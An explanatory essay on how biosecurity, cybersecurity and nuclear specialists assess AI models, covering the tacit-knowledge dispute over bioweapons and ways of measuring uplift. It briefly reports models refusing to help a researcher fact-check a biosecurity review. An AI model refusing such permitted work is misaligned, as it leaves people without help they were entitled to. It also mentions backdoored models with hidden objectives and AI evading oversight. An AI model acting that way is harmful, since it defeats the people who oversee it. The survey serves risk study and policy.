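# Biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear specialists in AI risk assessment

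## Three security fields and what it means to join an expert community

Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or get nuclear material. They turn to domain specialists from biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear security who worked on these dangers before AI became a concern. These specialists write test questions, try to get dangerous answers out of models, run experiments with volunteers and advise on when a developer should add safeguards.

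This work overlaps with the AI safety field, which consists of the researchers and organisations that mainly work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that escape human control. Specialists and safety researchers now share projects and sometimes employers, so an outsider could easily take them for one group. Whether they are one group depends on what it takes to belong to a community of experts.

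### What the three fields protect against

Biosecurity protects people, animals and crops against harmful organisms and toxins, especially those released on purpose. Its practitioners work in public-health agencies, universities, defence laboratories, firms that make synthetic DNA and a few non-profits. They have very few attacks to study. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 article, cites an earlier risk analysis that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Of those 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anybody; they infected 17 people in the United States and killed five. Estimates of the chance of a much larger attack therefore rest mostly on what seems technically possible. Experiments only partly fill the gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),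 a survey of the evidence written for governments, explains that a realistic study of weapons work could break national security law or the treaties against such weapons. Its results could also be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. Researchers often study harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data against intrusion, theft and sabotage. Its specialists work in companies' security teams, software firms, consultancies and intelligence agencies, and some look for flaws independently. Attacks happen all the time, and the field counts them. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the nineteenth edition of an annual survey, draws on more than 31,000 real incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches at organisations in 145 countries. But Bengio and colleagues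 point out that reports of attacks are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because a rise may also come from better detection or other causes.

Nuclear security protects weapons, the materials for them and other radioactive sources against theft, smuggling and sabotage. The closely related field of arms control deals with limits on states' arsenals and how to check that states keep to them. Specialists in both work at weapons laboratories, regulators, ministries, universities and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and much of what they know is secret by law. The incidents on record fall far short of the event that nuclear specialists fear most. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 cases from 1993 through 2025 in which material was outside regulatory control, of which 359 probably involved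 trafficking or malicious use. For 2024 alone, the IAEA (2025) reported 147 incidents. Three were likely malicious or connected with trafficking, and the intent behind another 21 could not be determined. Attacks on the industry itself are rarer, and *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* counts 91 in half a century, with 19 deaths and 117 injuries. Just over half of the injuries came from a single violent protest against a planned waste dump in South Korea.

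The fields also overlap, so a specialist's employer doesn't reliably indicate the specialist's subject. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, paid for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a biology experiment for which OpenAI provided access to its models.

### Why developers need outside knowledge

Suppose a model explains to a beginner why a laboratory culture keeps dying. An engineer at the company can tell that the answer is fluent, but probably not whether it is right, whether any textbook would have given the same advice, or whether it supplies the one thing a beginner would have missed. The danger depends largely on that last point, which only someone who knows the laboratory work can judge.

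Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That judgement concerns biology as much as software. The same survey cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Such a comparison needs experts both to set worthwhile problems and to provide the scores that the model is compared with.

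Cybersecurity is a partial exception. A computer can often check by itself whether a model's attack on a test machine succeeded. But experience defending networks helps in judging whether the test machine resembles a network that somebody is actively defending.

### Misuse, uplift and loss of control

Developers mostly ask domain specialists about misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, and Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction. They define it as scenarios in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people can regain control only with extreme sacrifice, or never. It would require systems able to undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Expertise in viruses or reactors has little to offer on propensity, which is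 the subject of much of the AI safety field's own research.

The border is not sharp. Someone might tamper with a model during its development and give it a hidden objective, so that it later works against its users. The harm would then involve both a deliberate human act and the system's own behaviour. Whether this is feasible in practice remained an open question in the survey. Hacking skill also matters on both sides, since it could help a criminal or help a system evade human oversight.

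Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measures a narrow version of this, whether novices with a language model outperform novices who have only the internet. Uplift can occur without misuse, as when a medical student learns faster with a model. Specialists measure uplift because it bears on how much harm misuse could do, but estimating that harm also requires assumptions about who would attempt misuse and what materials they would have.

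How large an uplift seems also depends on how one states it. In a hypothetical trial, 2 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 6 of 100 succeed with a model. It is correct to say either that the model tripled the success rate or that it added four percentage points, and a newspaper and a sceptic will choose different figures.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects these usages. The research organisation RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but does not define a method. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change from one model version to the next. Two reports of "uplift"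 may therefore be about different things, so a reader has to check what each one compares.

### Haas's four criteria

The political scientist Peter Haas supplied the standard account of what binds experts together when they influence policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, describes an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from several disciplines. They have in common:

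1. A shared set of normative and principled beliefs, which gives them a value-based reason for acting.
2. Shared causal beliefs. Members derive these from analysing the practices that produce the central problems of their domain, and use them to trace how possible policies connect with the outcomes they want.
3. Shared notions of validity, which Haas glosses as "intersubjective, internally defined criteria for weighing and validating knowledge" in their domain.
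4. A common policy enterprise, meaning common practices tied to the problems on which they bring their competence to bear, "presumably out of the conviction that human welfare will be enhanced".

A group must meet all four criteria, which excludes many that look like candidates. A profession fails the first. Economists share methods and a body of knowledge, but only a subgroup with its own values and programme, such as the Keynesians, could count as an epistemic community. Likewise, virologists are not an epistemic community merely because they share a profession. An interest group fails the second criterion because its members need not agree on what causes what. Haas adds a useful test, which is that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

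He also allows for allies who help an epistemic community without belonging to it. Some of the natural scientists who worked on pollution in the Mediterranean sided with an ecological epistemic community and shared some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns, though not all of its values. A biosecurity specialist who worries about misuse but not about loss of control might be a similar kind of ally.

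Haas wrote mainly about governments, and his criteria seem to be ones that a group either meets or fails. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) argues that such communities also try to persuade companies and other non-state bodies, and that they vary in strength. She proposes to gauge their internal cohesion by four variables: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, which professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. Not every variable has to be strong. Her main claim, that more cohesive communities have more influence, is a hypothesis for others to test. Cohesion also doesn't require unanimity, if Adler (1992) is right that the American experts behind nuclear arms control comprised several factions.

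The most useful part of Cross's revision for the specialists is a list of questions for judging whether an official committee has become an epistemic community, as she argues it can. She asks whether the group produces more than its formal task demands, whether its members meet informally outside work, and whether they hold norms that do not come with the job. Governments may bring the people together, but the members become a community through their own initiative. The same questions would apply to a panel that an AI developer has assembled.

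### Joining, importing and being consulted

A specialist **joins** the AI safety field by doing lasting work in it and sharing its beliefs and policy aim. The beliefs correspond to Haas's first three criteria and the aim to his fourth. Lasting work is closer to what Cross looks for, since norms and a common culture take time to form. One sign of it is that the person keeps working on AI risk after their first contract ends. Public statements are also evidence, especially if the specialist argues in their own name that advanced AI could cause severe harm and gives reasons that go beyond their original subject. Support for the field's policies is stronger evidence when no employer has asked for it. Any one of these signs can mislead, because people may stay in a job for the salary or sign an open letter for many different reasons.

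**Importing** happens when a method from an older field changes what counts as evidence about AI, whether or not the person who brought the method stays. The signs are that AI researchers with no training in the older field start to use the method, developers cite it when they make release decisions, and findings obtained without it are given less weight.

The randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to have or lack the thing being tested, is one standard being brought into AI risk assessment from other fields. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials. One calls for any new causal claim to rest on a result so strong that chance alone would produce it at most once in 200 trials if AI access made no difference. Publishing guidelines does not ensure that people follow them, but Bengio and colleagues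 already criticise earlier uplift studies for small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, as a medical statistician would. That suggests the standard has begun to affect how studies are judged. The guidelines draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, however, and not on any of the three security fields. Biosecurity specialists run such trials but did not invent them, so their field should not get all the credit for introducing them.

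**Being consulted** means answering a question that someone else has chosen. The people asking also set the scope, usually in a contract, and decide what to do with the answer. The specialist may never learn what they decided. Consultation can still matter a great deal. Haas observes that officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they already want, then find that the experts have changed its direction.

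Specialists' role can also go beyond being consulted. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) places specialists from adjacent domains among the evaluators and standard-setters for AI, where they define risks and safety thresholds as well as assess systems. By helping to define a threshold, they help decide what question an assessment must answer.

One person can have more than one of these relationships. A biologist might answer a developer's questions, publish a trial design that AI researchers adopt, and work at an AI safety organisation whose aims she shares.

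### Three invented cases

A developer might pay a virologist by the hour to question a model. She receives a list of topics, records which answers worry her and sends an invoice. She has been consulted, but the arrangement doesn't show what she believes about AI. If the company keeps her scoring guide and other laboratories begin to demand it, she has also imported a method into AI risk assessment, perhaps without knowing it. If she goes on to spend years on the problem unprompted and campaigns for the policies that safety researchers want, because she has come to share their reasons, she has joined their community, and her hourly rate has no bearing on any of these distinctions.

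An arms-control scholar on a developer's permanent staff has lasting work, but that alone does not mean he has joined the expert community. If his whole job is to decide whether the model's answers about nuclear matters are too revealing, under a policy that others wrote, and he regards loss of control as science fiction, he is in effect a permanently employed consultant. If he instead persuades the company to accept outside inspection of its safety claims, on the model of treaty verification, he is importing, and he might also be joining if he holds the beliefs behind it. His policy aim is hard to observe while he works there, because it is difficult to separate from his employer's. The best evidence would be a position he took against the company's interest, or one he kept after leaving.

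A security researcher who finds a flaw in a model and reports it unasked fits the three relations least well. She was not consulted, because nobody asked her a question. One report is not lasting work, and she may have no view about advanced AI. She may follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, her field's custom of telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. If the developer responds by opening a channel for such reports and treating them as evidence about its models' safety, her field's practice has changed the developer's, which is importing. If the developer ignores her report, none of the three relations applies, even though she may know something about the model that its makers do not.

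## Tacit knowledge and the dispute among biosecurity specialists

Biosecurity specialists mostly agree that making a biological weapon takes skill, but they disagree about how much of that skill a person could get from AI-generated text. The disagreement is older than today's AI models. It concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice, or hold as a team, and have not fully captured in writing.

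Specialists still quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) illustrates it with hobbyists in Manchester who had built their own machine for copying DNA. The hardest part turned out to be loading the samples with a pipette, a hand-held tool for moving small amounts of liquid. The more experienced members said the proper technique had taken them weeks to learn.

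### Forms of tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has argued for years that tacit knowledge keeps biological weapons out of most people's reach. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, distinguishes several places where such knowledge sits:

- **Personal knowledge** belongs to one person, who built it up over years and may be unaware of parts of it. A technician might handle a culture in a way that keeps it alive, never notice doing so, and therefore never write it down. A colleague can pick up the habit only by working beside her for a long time.
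- **Communal knowledge** belongs to a team. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up.
- **Organisational knowledge** lies in an institution's culture and in how it arranges work, for instance in whether the people who design a process ever meet the people who have to run it.

Jefferson and colleagues use a different scheme, from the sociologist Harry Collins, which includes a category missing from this list. "Weak" tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they were unable or unwilling to or because it wasn't practical. This category matters a great deal for AI, since a model might piece such knowledge together from scattered hints and state it on request. Much of the dispute is about how much tacit knowledge is weak.

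### The de-skilling argument

"De-skilling" means that a technology reduces the skill a task requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same warning attached since the 1980s to one innovation after another, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, gene editing and now AI. Applied to AI models, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lack of expertise is the main barrier to biological weapons.
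2. Most of that expertise can be put into words.
3. AI models supply those words accurately when a person needs them.
4. So AI models lower the barrier.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that the person can act on the words and could not have found equally useful words elsewhere. If either assumption is false, there is no uplift.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley fully accepts premise 1. In her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she treats lack of access to expertise as the greatest barrier. She rejects premise 2, and she rejects premise 3 when the user is a beginner who cannot tell good advice from bad. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for RAND, defend premises 2 and 3 but reject the sceptics' version of premise 1, in which the missing expertise is tacit.

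*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, acknowledges another common objection to Premise 1, that the "true" bottleneck is getting materials and equipment. It answers that automation and outsourcing may ease this bottleneck, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

Rejecting premise 1 need not be reassuring, though. If the skills are easy to learn without a model, the model lowers the barrier less only because the barrier was already low.

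Specialists disagree less about the conclusion than it seems. They argue mostly over how far the barrier drops and for whom. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley allows that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, though the experts would still have to check the advice in the laboratory.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Her main historical evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute had designed an anthrax weapon, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was to produce it. The plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon from them. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, the plant needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to its equipment, its staff's knowledge and local conditions. It took five years to achieve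 production, and the result differed from the institute's design. A Soviet smallpox weapon also depended on its designers coming to the production site.

If these state-backed professionals could not work from the documents, a few untrained people with a chatbot seem much less likely to succeed. That is a strong argument against a recipe being enough, but a weaker one about AI models, because a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer follow-up questions. The visitors from Russia presumably gave explanations as well as demonstrations, and it is hard to tell from the history how much each contributed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley grants that scientists who work side by side can put some of their tacit knowledge into words.

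Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also reconstructed this history from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. A review of the book for the Arms Control Association notes that much of the current knowledge about these programmes emerged only after 1991. Kathleen Vogel, who trained as a biochemist and now studies science and technology as social activities, reached a similar view in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, concluding that a militarily useful weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". But her case was also a former Soviet production facility, in Kazakhstan, so it adds less evidence than a second country's programme would.

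### The novice and the later stages

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues, without relying on Soviet history, that a person who lacks basic training in a subject cannot tell whether a model's advice about it is right. She cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. She adds that even error-free advice doesn't give the reader laboratory skill or the expertise to adjust a procedure to local conditions such as the water and equipment.

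The worry about errors weakens as models become more accurate, and they have improved quickly. Even a perfect score on a written test wouldn't address the worry about hands-on skill and local conditions, because that worry doesn't depend on accuracy.

She also objects that most assessments consider only whether a lone actor or small group could design a dangerous organism. To turn it into a weapon, people also have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable, test it and find a way to deliver it. Each stage calls for different skills, and both the American and the Soviet programmes at times lost material to contamination or had it fail partway through. Covert programmes face further difficulty because most start with little relevant expertise, and the ways they organise themselves to avoid detection also stop their members learning from one another.

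This part of her argument applies to small groups only to the extent that they need what a military needs. A state programme had to produce large amounts of a reliable weapon. A small group with a lower standard might be able to skip some of that work, but it would have far fewer people to do the rest.

Because she sees expertise and the joining-up of stages as the real obstacles, she advises governments to make both harder to achieve. Export controls do this by forcing a covert programme to buy mismatched equipment from several suppliers and then work out how to use it together. Inspections can do it even when they catch nobody, since past programmes have stopped work or moved equipment just because a visit was possible. Before governments regulate AI, she wants researchers to watch what scientists can actually do with AI tools and where they get stuck.

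### The "myths" of 2014

Jefferson and colleagues had made much of this case before anyone was worrying about chatbots. Their target was synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer, and they identified five "myths" in policy discussions of it:

1. Synthetic biology reduces the skill that biological work takes, which helps terrorists use new advances.
2. Amateur biologists could provide terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment.
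3. Cheap DNA synthesis will make dangerous organisms easier to create.
4. Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
5. Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill on a mass scale.

They used "myth" to mean an assumption that people repeat as if it needed no evidence, not a falsehood, and they said plainly that a threat exists. Against the first myth, they cited studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer biological systems. Senior academics gave the teams considerable guidance, the biology students still did most of the laboratory work, and one student gave it up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics.

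They also drew an analogy with aircraft. Engineers build planes systematically from standard parts, but that doesn't enable a member of the public to build one and fly it. Standardisation removes the need for some craft skills and may create a need for new ones.

Their best example came from Vogel. In 2002 a research team made poliovirus from mail-order DNA and published its method, and many people feared that the article would serve as a recipe. Vogel interviewed the researchers and found that one of the most difficult steps relied on craft techniques that were specific to the laboratory and not evident from the published protocols.

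In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, both then working for an American synthetic biology centre, accepted that tacit knowledge was an important barrier but expected engineers to remove it. They described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues noted the awkward result that the danger looks greatest to people who believe the field's most ambitious promises.

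In a follow-up, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) searched influential policy reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology and found the term "tacit knowledge" in none of them. An article on synthetic biology by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker that left the idea out had 96 citations, while a later one that discussed it at length had five. The idea was not entirely neglected, since the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (2013) had already published Vogel's argument in its journal, next to an article on tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons.

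### The case against the barrier

By 2025, some specialists thought the position had reversed and AI developers were relying too much on tacit knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. In the first version, from June 2025, they argued that assessors wrongly assume biological weapons require skills that are hard to put into words, and that their benchmarks miss how AI could help both beginners and people with some skill.

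Brent and McKelvey hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone expresses it in words, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the paper from the University of Virginia. They break "tacit knowledge" down into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each. Where it can, they attribute the supposed barrier to a gap in the documentation.

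Brent and McKelvey support this with three kinds of evidence. The first is the case of the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned largely from the internet, but he carried out difficult chemical work, dealt with unexpected problems and recorded what he had learned for others to use. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. Second, they review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, which suggest to them that text can convey such procedures. Third, they asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

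The bomber is a counterexample to the claim that demanding technical projects always need a team or an apprenticeship, but his case is weaker evidence about biology. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised knowledge matters more for biological weapons than for other weapons. A chemical synthesis could have more steps and still tolerate more mistakes. One success is also weak evidence of how often such people succeed, because those who fail at home rarely become case studies.

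She replies that the definition is too narrow. Some tacit knowledge does become explicit when people talk, and she thinks analysts have mistaken that portion for the whole. Something essential may remain even after analysts show that many capabilities can be put into words. But showing this does shift some of the burden of proof to sceptics, who should be able to say roughly what remains and why an attacker would need it.

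The poliovirus test allows an unusually direct comparison between the two sides, because it concerns the same virus that Vogel studied. She found that the written record left out something the researchers needed, while Brent and McKelvey found the models' guidance accurate. Both findings could be right. The missing knowledge may have been of the weak kind, which other scientists have since written down and models have learned. Or the guidance may be accurate but incomplete, leaving a beginner unable to carry out the lab work. Conversations with a model cannot show which explanation is correct, even with newer models, which would probably do better than those from 2024.

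### How hard is laboratory work?

A more recent attack on the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier came in October 2026 from scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, who drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, criticises the term for covering everything from using a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. The paper proposes ranking skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a whole procedure takes weeks to months, adapting it to local conditions takes months to years, and solving new kinds of failure takes years.

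They agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they dispute that an attacker needs it. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

Jefferson and colleagues took the iGEM competition as evidence that beginners need a lot of guidance. Jia and colleagues cite its 7,500 students a year, and the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, as evidence that ordinary people learn these skills quickly. These claims can both be true, because the students have teachers. The figures show that basic competence is common among people with instruction, but they are weaker evidence of how someone working alone and in secret would manage. Jia and colleagues still estimate that learning without supervision would take only weeks.

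SecureBio's other contribution is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about why laboratory work has gone wrong. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, told 80,000 Hours that experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialities and that OpenAI's o3 scored about 45%. He thinks this refutes the claim that AI could never overcome tacit barriers, but concedes that such a test doesn't measure physical skills. Written answers can only test knowledge that someone has put into words, so the result is good evidence for premises 2 and 3 where troubleshooting is concerned, but little evidence about manual skill.

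Both sides also cite the same historical case. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and microbiologists on its staff, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in the 1990s but made nobody ill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the cult's specialists failed because they lacked experience of the particular steps. Moulange replies that a model today could help with some of their publicly known mistakes. That seems plausible for simple errors of fact, but less so for errors of judgement that the cult's own microbiologists didn't recognise.

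Several writers hold positions in between. Revill and Jefferson argued before chatbots arrived that information technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge, but that ignoring what was left distorted people's view of the threat. Lalitha Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher, thinks interactive training and laboratory automation might erode it further. Sundaram also cites a 2025 finding by the US National Academies that AI tools for biology do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical organism. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise transferable. On that view, tacit knowledge is a real but temporary barrier, and a developer would have to keep checking whether it is still there.

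### Which expert to ask

A developer that decides to consult biosecurity experts still has to choose which kind, because they differ in training and in the evidence they use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doctorate is in the economics of development, and she works in a school of policy and government. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris wrote from a social science department at King's College London. All four studied programmes, laboratories and policy meetings through interviews, documents and observation, usually to find out why organised efforts succeed or fail. The SecureBio group are laboratory scientists, Moulange's doctorate is in machine learning for biostatistics, and Brent is a molecular biologist. They rely mostly on test scores, conversations with models and experience at the bench to judge whether a model's advice is right and how hard a task is to learn.

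The dispute doesn't divide neatly between social and natural scientists. Vogel has a doctorate in biological chemistry, and in *AI and bio threat assessments* she calls the possibility of AI contributing to biological weapons "distant". Olvera, who defends the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier, works for an AI policy institute.

Assessments from the same institution can also differ. Walsh (2024) recounts that in early 2024 RAND researchers had 15 small groups plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot, and concluded that language models did not increase the risk. Brent and McKelvey published their warning with RAND less than two years later. In August 2026 Steph Guerra, lead author of another RAND report, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The three assessments used different methods and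 partly different models, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but a company could cite RAND in support of either alarm or calm.

An earlier American controversy shows how advice can depend on which experts are chosen and what they examine. In 2011 two research teams wanted to publish experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between mammals. A government advisory board first recommended withholding the methods, then changed its mind. Vogel criticised the process in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, published in 2014. The board had examined the written details and talked to the two lead scientists, but it made no site visits and held no in-depth interviews with the teams. It therefore could not judge how much their success depended on skills that the manuscripts left out. A developer that shows specialists only a model's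 written answers gives them a similarly partial view.

If a model gives excellent advice on a failing experiment, a virologist might report that it performs like a good postdoctoral researcher and recommend more safeguards. A historian of weapons programmes might report that the advice addresses one difficulty among dozens and recommend watching for the people and equipment that a real programme would need. Both reports would be competent, but they would seem to conflict because the specialists answered different questions. The developer would do better to ask both specialists which premise they doubt and what result would change their minds.

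This also affects whether biosecurity specialists are one community in Haas's sense. They share a concern about biological weapons, but on this subject they disagree about what causes a programme to fail and what counts as good evidence, which are his second and third criteria. Such a community can contain factions, as Adler found among arms controllers, but these factions don't always know each other's work. Moulange says he still meets specialists in biosecurity and security studies who call tacit knowledge insurmountable and have never heard of the virology test.

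Some of the evidence that might help the specialists agree is not public. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), governments and others keep key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse. But researchers can openly run trials with harmless laboratory tasks to test whether good advice makes up for a lack of hands-on experience, as the research organisation Active Site has done.

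## How uplift is measured in biology

Researchers test uplift in biology in three main ways. They put written questions to a model, set tasks that take hours at a computer, or watch beginners try to do laboratory work. The tests most like what an attacker would have to do are the slowest to run, so developers rely mostly on written questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the biological testing of eight developers in 2025 and found that published question sets were the most common kind of test.

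### Written questions

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. Specialists wrote the questions, and specialists who had not seen a question before answered it, which gave a human score to compare models with. Zhang and colleagues, who later used the test in a study of novices, say that each expert had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague.

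The experts' average of about 22% is low for people answering questions in their own field, but the scoring explains much of it. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. If a virologist judges 80% of statements correctly and her mistakes are independent, she will get a seven-statement question right about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Someone who judges 93% correctly would score about 60%, so a threefold gap in scores can come from a much smaller gap in judgement. The strict scoring is defensible because one wrong belief can ruin an experiment, but it makes the experts seem less knowledgeable than they are.

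The expert score is now mainly of historical interest. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to that. GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a newer version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts. But progress is no longer uniform. The model did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

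These scores leave out the questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, encountered such refusals while writing *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), which reviews hundreds of papers to see how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. He used a group of AI agents to check the facts in his draft, but nearly every model he tried ended up refusing because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

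A low score on a good benchmark is fairly strong evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can, because a person still has to ask the right questions and use the answers. When experts still outscored models, developers could use benchmarks to help rule out danger. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough, because models now beat experts on most of them.

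*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same set of answers. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer do much to distinguish models, but a harder group still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. This is a reason to keep the hard questions and to stop quoting averages across all questions.

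Developers are also asking specialists for different material. OpenAI built 100 routine tasks around raw experimental data. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. For another test, seven academics supplied 21 results from their own unpublished experiments, according to OpenAI's published account of its testing, quoted in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. It cannot have memorised unpublished results, so the test improves on older question sets, although 21 results are very few.

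### Tasks that take hours

Someone working on a biological project has to keep going after the first answer, notice mistakes and use other software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, points out that a model's ability also depends on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. Testing a model without scaffolding can therefore underestimate its ability.

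Longer tasks are meant to capture this. In one from October 2026, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with SecureBio, a coding agent has to rebuild a specialised biological AI tool from published papers about it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers publish only part of how their tool works, in some cases to limit misuse, and that this protects less if an agent can fill in the rest. SecureBio scored a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards at between 78% and 107% on these tasks, and in some cases the model did better than the published tools.

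OpenAI also had a firm called Sequitur Research test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out without human guidance. The project would have taken weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to run instruments and recover from its own mistakes. In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI admits that it has no threshold yet for a concerning score, so the specialists who design such a task still have to set one.

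All of these tests involve a model working alone, so they can't measure uplift directly. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. One group could use several leading models from 2025, and the other had only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

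The figure of 4.16 is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Novices without models answered about 5% of questions correctly, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, close to the reported rise from 5% to "over 17%". Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its original level, or by about 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, though novices with models still got most questions wrong.

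On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts in this comparison. Novices with models also outscored experts on human pathogens, but on molecular biology they scored 25.3% against the experts' 32.5%. Models made no clear difference on one task, a virus design problem. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so perhaps much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the human participants' instructions for the design task, and some models refused to answer it.

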